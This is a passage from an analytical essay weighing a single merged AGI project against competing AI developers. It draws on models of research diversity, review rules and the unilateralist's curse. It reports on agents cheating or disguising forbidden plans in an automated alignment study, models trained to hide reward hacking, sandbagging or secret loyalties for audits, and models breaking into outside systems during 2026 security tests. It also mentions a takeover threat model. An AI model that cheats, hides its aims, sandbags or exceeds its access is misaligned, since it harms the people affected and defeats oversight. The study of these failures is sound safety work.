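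He also tried a ring in which everyone could also see one particular member's results. It was less reliable than a plain ring but more reliable than a fully connected group. When he compared every possible network of six researchers, networks with fewer links tended to be more reliable, but it made no difference whether some members had many more links than others. So what matters in the model is how much researchers hear from each other, regardless of who employs them. Plan A's separate companies, which would publish nearly all their research, would resemble the fully connected group. A single project that kept its teams apart would be more like a ring.

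Zollman later found, in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2009), that strong initial beliefs can also keep a group exploring several options, because stubborn researchers don't give up after a few bad results. But when researchers were both stubborn and poorly informed about each other's work, they kept disagreeing and the group never settled on the truth. Competing AI companies could have the same problem if they are loyal to their own methods and secretive about their results.

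Zollman's historical example is the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which turned out to be largely right. On the usual account, doctors dropped it too early because they all accepted a 1954 study that seemed to refute it. However, researchers who later searched the medical literature from the decade before that study found that doctors had already abandoned the theory. The researchers doubt the case shows any harm from sharing results, and suspect better examples may be hard to find.

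### Only on hard problems

Zollman's simulated researchers had a very hard problem, in which one option succeeded 50% of the time and the other 50.1%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with a wider range of values. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%.

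The advantage also shrank in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring was right 100% of the time and the fully connected group 99.12%. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds to settle, while the fully connected group took 20. If each round lasted a week, the ring would take 38 years and the fully connected group less than five months.

Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that sharing less helps only when a group is small, gets little data at a time, and has to choose between options that are nearly equally good. Even then, they would prefer that some researchers keep exploring an option that looks worse, or that the group require more evidence before dropping it, both of which still let everyone use all the data. Rosenstock and colleagues also cite a model in which some researchers are biased and only try to persuade the others. Better-connected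 groups do better in that model, which is relevant to companies with products to defend.

Other research broadly agrees. *Value of cognitive diversity in science* (Pöyhönen, 2017) used a different kind of model and also found that diversity helps only when problems are difficult enough. The review article *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many things that help groups solve problems work by keeping several solutions under consideration for a while. These include sparse networks, people's reluctance to change their behaviour, and errors in communication.

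Hidden alignment failures may well be difficult enough. Suppose one repair reduces tampering to one job in 200, and another reduces it to one in 250. By the usual statistical standards, an engineer would need about 70,000 transcripts from each model to tell which repair was better, even if she caught every case of tampering.

But only bad luck misleads Zollman's simulated researchers, and enough data would correct it. Sharing fewer results wouldn't help with a blind spot that all researchers have, such as trusting a test that the AI model has learned to pass.

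These models therefore give some support for continuing to pursue several approaches, but not much for having several companies, since a single project could also fund rival teams.

### Thousands of automated researchers

AI systems can now do some alignment research, and a developer can run many copies of the same system. This could make labour much less scarce, but extra labour can help only up to a point.

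In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell criticises the usual growth models for assuming that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. In his example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. He argues that at any given time, researchers have limited means of dividing up work and combining the results. If those means don't improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, progress may accelerate more slowly than the models predict, or may stop accelerating.

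Trammell is writing about technological progress, and AI development in particular, but alignment research should face the same limits. More chips allow more experiments at once, but each experiment still has steps that must wait for earlier ones. AI systems might do some of the thinking faster. If Soares's 25 years consisted of 20 years of thinking and five of experiments, an AI that thought ten times faster than people would still need seven years, no matter how many copies of it were running.

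Copies of one model also tend to have the same biases. Trammell suspects that an Einstein and a Bohr could have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins. He thinks developers should eventually be able to make teams of AI researchers more varied than human teams, since artificial neural networks are easier to alter than brains. But he says today's AI teams are much less varied than human ones.

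An Anthropic study published in August 2026 shows what such copies can already do. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small, openly available models.

| Target failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request worded to get past its safeguards |
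| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says something it has the information to know is false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't |
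| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each failure. An agent would read a survey of earlier research, propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and post the results on a forum for the other four to build on. This went on for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving. The agents knew which public tests they had to improve on but couldn't see the questions. They also weren't allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model or significantly damage the target model's general abilities.

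Chen and colleagues measured how far each method closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. For example, going from 60% to 90% would close three-quarters of the gap. The agents' methods closed between 26% and 96% of it, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a test hidden from the agents. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents had only one test to improve on, their gains didn't carry over to other tests, which suggests that a repair needs several different checks.

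### The comparison with 28 humans

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas on seven of the ten failures. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. For all seven failures, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the humans earned $150 an hour.

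The contest was unequal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If random variation typically moved each score by five points, the best of 150 equally good methods would look about 13 points better than it really was. The size of the agents' lead also depends on whether averages or best methods are compared. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human proposals 20%, but Anthropic says Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The strongest alignment researchers might also have done better than these 28, especially with more time and resources.

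The study was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer title is more accurate, since the agents worked only on failures that researchers already knew how to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may be too new or too rare to have a test, so the agents would have nothing to improve on. They also didn't check whether the repairs would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

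### More labour, but not much diversity

The agents mostly chose the same methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour better answers over worse ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the published literature the agents had read. On two failures, the agents switched methods when another worked better. But over the runs, the variety of their ideas stayed flat or fell slightly while their scores kept rising.

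This lack of variety apparently didn't matter much for these problems, since starting each of five agents from a different human idea didn't improve their results. On the sycophancy problem, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1% when Chen and colleagues stopped them from reading each other's results. Sharing results seems to have helped, as Rosenstock and colleagues would expect on a problem with quick, clear feedback. But Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once, so this is weak evidence.

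In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues pushed the agents towards more unusual ideas by accepting only methods that an AI judge considered novel enough. In open-ended safety audits, the winning method did much better than the usual one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. So copies of one model add labour, but they don't seem to add much diversity unless researchers deliberately push for it.

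Using copies as checkers is riskier. The system that looked for cheating in the study ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents it was checking. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these involved submitting the same method again in the hope of scoring higher by luck, but some agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the system caught most of the cheating, because this model's attempts to cheat still tend to show up in its written reasoning. Chen and colleagues warn that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. If a later model did try, a checker built from the same model might have the same blind spots or even help it.

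A merged project could use models from all the companies it absorbed, though Kim and colleagues' results suggest that those models would still share many errors. It could also have its human experts look for faults that nobody has learned to measure, since automated labour is now plentiful for work on faults that people already understand. In that search, the differences between fifty experts would matter more than the number of hours they could work.

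Extra time would still help with slow tests. Chen and colleagues expect some of the harder failures to appear only after a model has worked on a task for days. Running thousands of copies of a model couldn't shorten a series of such tests if each depended on the result of the one before.

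## Chains of approval and independent deciders

Whatever method researchers use to find faults, someone still has to decide whether to release a model and whether to stop one. The outcome depends partly on how many people have to agree. A rule that suits one decision can be dangerous for the other, but people arguing about a single project often don't distinguish between the two.

### Two reviewers, in a chain or side by side

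In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985) compared two ways of organising people who judge proposals and sometimes make mistakes. In a hierarchy, a proposal reaches the second reviewer only if the first approves it, and goes ahead only if both do. In a polyarchy, either reviewer can approve it alone, so a proposal that one rejects gets another chance. Sah and Stiglitz were thinking of bureaucracies as hierarchies and markets as polyarchies.

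If each reviewer approves a proposal with probability *p*, a hierarchy of two approves it with probability *p*<sup>2</sup>. A polyarchy approves it with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)·*p*, because the second reviewer sees whatever the first rejects. The table shows the results when each reviewer approves 80% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones.

| Rule | Good proposals approved | Bad proposals approved |
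|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 80% | 20% |
| Both of two must approve (hierarchy) | 64% | 4% |
| Either of two can approve (polyarchy) | 96% | 36% |
| Two of three must approve | 90% | 10% |

The hierarchy approves very few bad proposals, but it also blocks more than a third of the good ones. A majority vote of three reviewers makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than one reviewer, but it needs more reviews. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) later worked out how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should require when reviews are costly.

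With two reviewers, the choice of rule matters only when they disagree. In this example they disagree about 32% of good proposals and 32% of bad ones, so a split verdict is no evidence of whether a proposal is good. If good and bad proposals are equally common, and a bad one does as much harm as a good one does good, the two rules perform equally well. When bad proposals are more common or more harmful, the hierarchy does better because it rejects proposals that split the reviewers. If releasing a dangerous model would do ten times as much harm as releasing a sound one would do good, the hierarchy is better unless more than ten in eleven proposed releases are sound.

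A polyarchy is better when reviewers are too cautious. If two independent reviewers each approved 60% of good proposals and 10% of bad ones, they would disagree on 48% of the good proposals and 18% of the bad. One approval should then be enough, provided that good and bad proposals are equally common and accepting a bad one does as much harm as accepting a good one does good.

Reviewers may also adjust their standards to the approval rule. A reviewer in a chain can be more lenient because a colleague will check too, while one who can approve a proposal alone has to be stricter, especially since others may already have rejected it. When Sah and Stiglitz let reviewers choose their own standards, the polyarchy did better in one example when most proposals were bad, which reversed their earlier result. But that example assumes that a strict enough reviewer never approves a bad proposal, and that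 a bad proposal loses no more than a good one gains. Neither assumption is safe for a model that may have a hidden fault.

### A second signature that adds nothing

The model assumes that reviewers make their mistakes independently. If they do, according to *Human fallibility and economic organization* (1985), enough reviewers in the right arrangement could decide perfectly, even if each did only slightly better than chance. Only the cost of the reviewers would prevent this. With the figures above, a majority vote among eleven reviewers would approve just over 1% of bad proposals.

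If two reviewers always agree, though, the hierarchy and the polyarchy each do exactly as well as one person. If there is an even chance that the reviewers share a blind spot and so act as one, the hierarchy approves 12% of bad proposals instead of 4%, and the polyarchy approves 28% instead of 36%. Shared errors therefore make a chain of approval less protective and letting people act alone less risky.

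Reviewers in a chain easily lose their independence. The second reviewer usually reads the first one's recommendation and may assume that someone has checked the details. In the invented company, if an engineer approved a release because the test log listed no failures, and a director approved it after reading the same log, the director's approval would not add an independent check.

### A test on 609 mutual funds

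*Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) was the first large test of the model, using 609 mutual funds that invested mainly in stocks. Buying a stock is like approving a proposal, and the stock's return over the next quarter shows whether the decision was good. Csaszar used analysts' descriptions to identify 324 funds with a single manager, 233 whose managers decided together, and 52 whose managers each bought stocks independently.

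The funds made 153,457 purchases over ten quarters, from late 2004 to early 2007. Some funds had better stocks to choose from than others, so Csaszar compared each fund's choices with 100,000 random portfolios drawn from the stocks the fund might have bought.

The results matched the model. Funds with independent managers bought 30% to 50% more stocks than those whose managers had to agree. They missed fewer good stocks and bought more bad ones. Funds with a single manager came in between, though the data couldn't clearly separate them from the others. Structure alone explained less than 1% of the variation in either kind of error, which Csaszar had expected because stock returns are hard to predict.

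The comparison wasn't a controlled experiment. The descriptions date from December 2007, after the purchases, but funds rarely changed their structure. When a description named several managers without explaining how they worked together, Csaszar assumed they had to agree.

The two kinds of error also cancelled out, so no structure picked stocks better overall than chance. Institutional Investor's *Mutual Fund Teams That Are More Democratic Outperform Their Autocratic Peers* describes other research in which more egalitarian teams earned higher returns. But an egalitarian team may still need every member to agree before it buys anything, so the finding doesn't show that managers should act alone.

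Missing a dollar of gains is as bad for a fund as losing a dollar. The two kinds of mistake are not equally bad for a developer deciding whether to release a dangerous model, and Csaszar recommends requiring everyone's approval when approving something bad is worse than rejecting something good.

Funds with independent managers also sold more stocks, but structure had no detectable effect on their errors in choosing what to sell. Managers told Csaszar that they thought carefully about purchases but often sold semi-automatically, for example through standing orders to sell if the price fell to a set level. An AI developer could similarly set some conditions in advance for halting a model, so that fewer people would have to agree at the time. But a well-concealed fault might never meet those conditions.

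### Releasing a model and raising an alarm

A dangerous release may be impossible to undo, so it should need everyone's approval. A single project can make that a rule, but separate companies can't do so by themselves because each can act without asking the others. Suppose five companies consider letting their models reason in signals that people can't read, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly deciding that this is safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one adopts the method is 67%.

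The same freedom to decide independently is an advantage for research ideas. If four companies reject a promising safety technique, a fifth may still try it, and testing it on a small model does little harm if it fails. A government could preserve this freedom in research while requiring a regulator's approval for releases, which would add a step to every company's chain of approval without merging the companies.

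One checker should be enough to raise an alarm. If three checkers each have a 60% chance of catching a fault, and they work independently, at least one will catch it 94% of the time, at least two 65% of the time, and all three only 22% of the time. A project that acted only when all three agreed would ignore most of the faults they found.

If everyone must approve a release, then any one person can block it. Sah and Stiglitz show that a hierarchy for approvals is therefore the same as a polyarchy for vetoes, apart from the communication required. A company can approve its own release without telling anyone, but someone who vetoes a release has to reach everyone who might otherwise go ahead. When companies compete, a checker at one of them usually has no way to do that, and no authority over the others even if she does.

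Inside a single project she might have both, but managers tend to send warnings up the same chain that approves releases. If a warning has to go through three managers and each forwards 80% of justified warnings, only 51% reach the top. So although there is a 94% chance that somebody catches the fault, there is only a 48% chance that the person who can stop the release hears about it.

Managers filter warnings partly to limit false alarms, not only to protect themselves. If each of the three checkers independently flags 10% of sound models by mistake, 27% of sound models will be flagged by at least one checker. A project that stopped for six months each time would lose years to false alarms, and its staff would soon learn to keep quiet. It would lose much less time if any one checker could pause work for a week or two while someone else investigated, and work resumed only with everyone's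 approval.

So one organisation can have both rules, provided that warnings don't pass through the people responsible for releasing the model. Hastings-Woodhouse's anonymous dissent channel would help, and the US Navy's submarine safety programme divides authority between separate offices for a similar reason. But a director who can dismiss the checkers or remove the rule can turn the project back into an ordinary chain of approval.

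### The most optimistic company decides

Separate companies may release too much even if they all want what is best for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who can each take an action that affects all the others. If each relies on her own judgement of whether the action would do good, the action will happen more often than is best.

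*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar problem at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since everybody else thought the item was worth less. Schubert (2022) gives examples from outside business, including the decision to introduce rabbits to Australia and the possibility of a single country trying to cool the climate by geoengineering.

Suppose releasing a model would do one unit of net harm. Five companies estimate the effect independently, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. Each company has a 16% chance of wrongly expecting the release to do good. The chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is 58%. If the release needed majority approval, the chance of wrongly approving it would be only 3%.

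Companies that know about the curse could correct for it by requiring a larger expected benefit before they act. In this example, the combined chance would fall back to 16% if each company acted only when it expected a benefit of more than about 0.8 units. But in a race, a company that makes this correction risks losing to one that doesn't.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone. Schubert mentions group decisions, discussion beforehand, and a norm of deferring to others as ways to avoid the curse. A merger would leave only one organisation able to act, but the risk would still depend on its internal rules. A director who could release the model on her own judgement would have the same 16% chance of making the mistake as each company had. If she also needed the approval of an independent safety chief, the chance would fall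 to 2.5%.

The post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes the principle, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support it. The objection seems strongest when acting alone means raising an alarm, as a whistleblower does. A norm of deferring to colleagues could silence the only engineer who had noticed the tampering. If she reports it to an inspector and turns out to be wrong, the inspector can drop the matter, whereas a release may be impossible to take back.

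### More projects, more risky draws

The curse depends on companies disagreeing about the same action. Some supporters of a merger make a related argument that would apply even if all the companies agreed. They argue that each project that builds AGI risks building one with the wrong aims, so having fewer projects would mean taking that risk fewer times.

This argument assumes that one unsound AGI could be catastrophic, even if someone else had already built a sound one. Its supporters think attack is easier than defence here, because people are easy to kill and an AI might be able to gain control by threatening only a few of them.

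If five projects each have an independent 5% risk of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 23%. If they would all fail together for the same reason, the chance stays at 5%. Correlation is the main worry about a single project, but correlation between separate projects reduces the added risk of having several.

The table uses the same idea of shared fate as the earlier formula for shared blind spots. The second column shows how high the single project's own risk would have to be for a merger to gain nothing.

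| Chance that the five projects share one fate | Risk of at least one disaster | Compared with one company's 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | 4.5 times |
| 25% | 18% | 3.6 times |
| 50% | 14% | 2.8 times |
| 75% | 9% | 1.9 times |
| 100% | 5% | The same |

If supporters of a merger answer the worry about blind spots by saying that today's companies already share them, they therefore have to accept a figure further down the table, where the benefit of merging is smaller.

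A single project's risk might be below 5%, since it wouldn't be racing its former competitors, but it could also be much higher. In the earlier example with four checkers, raising the chance of a shared blind spot from 10% to 50% made them about four times as likely to miss a fault. A similar increase in the project's overall risk would cancel nearly all the benefit of having one chance of failure instead of five independent ones.

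The project's risk would also depend on who ran it. *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) found that the quality of managers varies more over time when the authority to appoint them is more centralised. A government that agreed to a merger because it trusted the first director could end up with a much worse one a few years later.

Merging only the American companies would reduce the risk less. If four of the five projects are American and one is Chinese, a merger would leave two projects and cut the total risk from 23% to about 10%, assuming the merged project's risk was also 5%. If the merged project's risk was 19%, the merger would not reduce the total risk.

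A single owner can run several independent risks. A project that built five generations of AGI, each with an independent 5% risk of disaster, would also have a 23% chance of disaster overall. A merger reduces the number of these risks only if the merged project builds fewer risky systems than the companies would have built between them.

Opponents of a merger reject the assumption that one bad project is enough to cause a catastrophe. One careful company could find and share a way to align AGI, or produce evidence of danger that persuades everyone else to stop. As with separate base models, its reliable systems might also help people contain a faulty one.

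When at least one of five independent projects went wrong, the sound systems would have to prevent disaster 78% of the time to bring the total risk down to 5%, the same as for a single project with one company's risk. The required figure is the same if all five projects sometimes fail together, because in those cases separate projects do no worse than a merged one. Nobody has measured how often sound systems could contain a faulty one. Containment is probably easier while AI systems are no more capable than the people watching them, so having several projects may become more dangerous as the systems improve.

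## Pooled data, incident records and model access

Supporters of a single project expect it to find faults in its models sooner than competing projects would, because its staff could see every model, all the training data and every past failure. Researchers have tested part of this claim by planting faults in models and giving auditors different kinds of access. The break-ins of 2026 provide evidence about another part, because some of the developers had held the relevant records for months.

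### Looking for planted faults

In 2025, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and his colleagues trained a model to pursue a form of reward hacking and conceal that aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four skilled teams investigated the model without knowing the aim, and three found it. The teams had no sound models to examine, so the experiment couldn't show how often they would mistake a sound model for a faulty one.

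Sheshadri and colleagues compared more kinds of access. They made 56 versions of an openly available model, each with one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained each version not to confess its habit. An AI auditor investigated each version and made ten guesses about the habit, succeeding if any of them was right.

| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
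|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second AI that writes many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus records of 50 earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that alters the model's internals to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The most successful tool doesn't require access to the model's internals, so a company could let outsiders use it without giving them the weights. Tools that read or alter the internals raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on the versions that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on versions with stronger training against confessing.

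The poor result with earlier records weakens the case that a shared archive will reveal faults. With the records, the auditor spotted models that gave in to mistaken users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17 without them. But it recognised a bias towards animal welfare in only 37 attempts, compared with 60 with chat alone. Auditors that read the records questioned the model only about a third as often, and half of them used their questions to check ideas from the records. People with a large archive might also search mainly for the faults already in it.

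One planted habit resembled the tampering in the invented example. The model wrote code that produced the expected test answers without solving the problem, and presented it as a complete solution. A tool for reading the model's internals gave the auditor a direct clue by showing signs of programming-contest formats, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the habit.

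The auditor ran on a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable auditor might have followed the clue. None of the tools let it read the training data, which a single owner could provide, so the study tests only part of what a merged project would offer.

Permission to retrain a model may be more useful than permission to inspect its internals. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run largely by staff of Britain's AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their abilities during tests, and another team had to identify those two. The second team first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internals. It identified one of the two, missed the other and wrongly flagged the other three models.

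The team then got up to 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the hidden abilities and exposed the model the team had missed. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so the team still judged only two of the five correctly, one fewer than if it had called them all honest.

In this contest, fixing the faults was easier than detecting them. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training as a precaution, even if they can't tell whether a model is hiding anything. However, the contest involved one team of auditors and a few artificial faults, which may have been easier to remove than ones that arise on their own.

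Knowing what to look for also helps auditors. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors who could only question a model failed to detect its secret loyalty unless they already knew whom it served.

### Two rivals test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's released models. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved. They exchanged results before publishing their reports on 27 August.

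Anthropic tested four OpenAI models that newer ones have since replaced. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with clearly harmful requests. Every model from both companies sometimes encouraged users who seemed delusional, and Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did so especially often. But OpenAI's o3 was at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's models, a result that Anthropic had no commercial reason to exaggerate.

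OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's. They were worse than o3 at resisting some attempts to trick them into breaking their rules. When asked factual questions without web access, they refused up to 70% of the time, so they made few false claims but weren't very useful.

Neither report lists which faults were new to the model's owner. OpenAI had already seen similar results for its reasoning models, and it considered most of the weaknesses Anthropic found to be existing research priorities, though it valued Anthropic's tests in areas it had paid less attention to, such as whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour. Anthropic learned about limitations in its own models. The exercise gave each company some new tests and an outside check on its conclusions, but it isn't clear that either found a serious fault the other had missed.

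Testing an unfamiliar model also produced misleading results. Anthropic had built its test software for Claude, and two of the OpenAI models made obvious mistakes with it in about 6% of conversations. In one set of tests, OpenAI's automatic grader rated the Claude models slightly easier to trick than OpenAI's own reasoning models. OpenAI's staff read the conversations and concluded that most of the difference came from errors by the grader, which often missed Claude's subtler refusals.

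In a merged project, people who knew both families of models could avoid many of these errors. But they might also gradually settle on one set of tests, which would reduce the benefit of having a second group. Bowman and colleagues expect such exchanges to remain a small part of their work because organising them takes so much effort. They think publishing the tests would often be easier, and a company can do that without giving a rival access to its systems.

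### The break-ins of 2026

Developers learned much more from accidents in 2026. During security tests, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into outside systems without permission. The OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face began in OpenAI's own test environment, while the other cases in the table happened in tests run by the contractor Irregular.

| Developer and target | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | When it became public |
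|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 23–27 July, from its own review | 30 July |
| OpenAI: a real website | May | 29 July, from Irregular | August |
| Meta: an outside service | May | Late July, from Irregular | First week of August |
| Google: three companies' systems | May | Late July, from Irregular | 18 September |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI |

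The May dates and Irregular's account of when it told the developers come from *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin puts all the Irregular cases in May, although Anthropic's earliest was in April. The first two dates for the Hugging Face break-in come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026.

Another case doesn't fit this pattern. On 4 August, the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so this wasn't a set-up mistake.

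Anthropic's search shows that holding the records isn't enough to find the errors in them. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed involved unauthorised access. A random sample of 600 runs would have had a 2.5% chance of including any of the six, and raising that chance to 95% would have required a sample of about 55,000. Anthropic found them within days because it knew from OpenAI's disclosure to check whether any model had reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed off.

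Irregular was in the best position to connect the cases because it ran tests for all four companies. It didn't know anything was wrong until Anthropic told it on 27 July, and within two days it had notified OpenAI. Seeing all four companies' tests didn't help Irregular detect the fault, but it did help spread the warning after someone else had detected it.

### What a shared record could have prevented

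A shared incident record probably wouldn't have prevented the May cases by itself, because nobody had noticed the April case and so nobody could have entered it. If Anthropic had caught it within a few days and told Irregular's other clients, those clients could have checked the test environment before their own models took the same tests. In that case, the record might have prevented all the May cases.

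The Hugging Face break-in had a different cause. Irregular had left its test environment connected to the internet, whereas in a test OpenAI ran itself, models exploited a previously unknown software flaw. A report on the earlier cases wouldn't have revealed that flaw, but it could have warned OpenAI that models might attack real systems if they found a way out. OpenAI might then have watched the tests more closely. The same warning might have helped the AI Security Institute, depending on when its test took place.

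Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its systems and announced it four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible. The evidence was in Hugging Face's systems, so even someone with complete access to every AI developer's records would not have seen it.

After July, a shared record could mainly have saved time. Google's case became public about seven weeks after Irregular told the developers. Because each company made its own announcement, it looked as if several models had escaped from several companies. Constantin points out that the story seemed to be about what models can do, when much of it was about one supplier's mistake. SC Media reports that Irregular eventually traced its clients' cases to a single test scenario and fixed it. An early description of the fault would still have helped companies that used other contractors look for the same mistake in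 their own tests.

Reporting can help companies learn of a shared fault much sooner. If five companies have the same fault and each has a 10% chance of noticing it in any given month, a company on its own would take ten months on average. If the first to notice told the others immediately, all five would know after about two and a half months on average. If it took seven weeks to tell them, they would know after about four months. Either a single owner or five owners with a duty to report could pass on the news immediately.

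The calculation assumes that the companies notice faults independently, which is less likely if they share a contractor. A single project could have the same problem if it used one test environment for all its models.

### A valve that stuck twice

The nuclear industry had already learned that a warning can fail to reach the people who need it. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. The shift supervisor that day later wrote *TMI operators did what they were trained to do* (Derivan, 2014). In his introduction to the article, Rod Adams writes that the event began almost exactly like the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979.

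The valve at Three Mile Island stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes. A light in the control room showed that the power holding the valve open had gone off, so the operators assumed that the valve had closed, but the light didn't show whether it had. The engineers in the invented company made a similar mistake when they took a test log with no failures as proof that all the tests had run.

The two plants had different owners, but Babcock & Wilcox had designed both reactors. Valves of this type had stuck open nine times at plants with its reactors before the accident, and the company hadn't told its customers. Thirteen months before the accident, one of its senior engineers urged the company to give operators clearer instructions. The warning got lost inside the company, and a presidential commission later concluded that the accident might not have happened if someone had acted on it.

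One organisation already had both the pooled record and an employee who understood the danger, so merging the power companies wouldn't have solved the problem. Operators at Three Mile Island needed someone to turn the reports from other plants into instructions and make sure the instructions reached them. Sending a copy to the federal regulator might not have been enough either, because it had communication problems of its own.

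After the accident, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise the standard of how companies train their staff and run their plants, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. The companies kept their own plants, so INPO shows that separate owners can set up a common safety body, but its founding alone doesn't prove that they shared later warnings any better.

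AI companies would probably find such a body harder to run. Most American power companies in 1979 served their own regions and had little to lose if other companies learned from their mistakes. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a report detailed enough to explain a fault might reveal how a developer trains its models.

### The Frontier Model Forum

AI developers already share some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined, its executive director told a congressional subcommittee (Meserole, 2026). The Forum has no Chinese members, and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, isn't on Meserole's list of members either.

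In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, vulnerabilities include any weakness that could compromise a model's safety or "intended functionality". A model's tampering with software tests would seem to qualify. Sharing is voluntary, though, and the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says that the members' lawyers helped decide what the agreement would cover.

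The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have used the agreement to exchange information about security vulnerabilities, collections of prompts that get past safeguards, and improved safety procedures. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance on prompts that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

All four companies in the table of break-ins had signed the agreement more than a year earlier. The exchange is confidential, so they may have warned each other in private. But OpenAI learned about its case from Irregular, and the public didn't hear about Google's until September. Contractors aren't members, so the agreement doesn't require a company like Irregular to report anything.

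Companies have a stronger reason to share information about attacks by outsiders than about their own mistakes. On 6 April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet (Google's parent) announced that they would use the Frontier Model Forum to share information about Chinese attempts to copy their models. All three would benefit from stopping the copying, and none had to admit a fault. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), published by the Washington think tank FDD, welcomed the plan but argued that further sharing would need more government oversight. The Forum (2026) also wants clearer rules and protections to give developers more reason to share.

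### What antitrust law gets in the way of

Antitrust law limits what competitors can agree on, and information they exchange can become evidence of an illegal agreement. The Forum says its legal arrangements keep its exchanges within the law. Antitrust law probably hinders some steps of error correction more than others.

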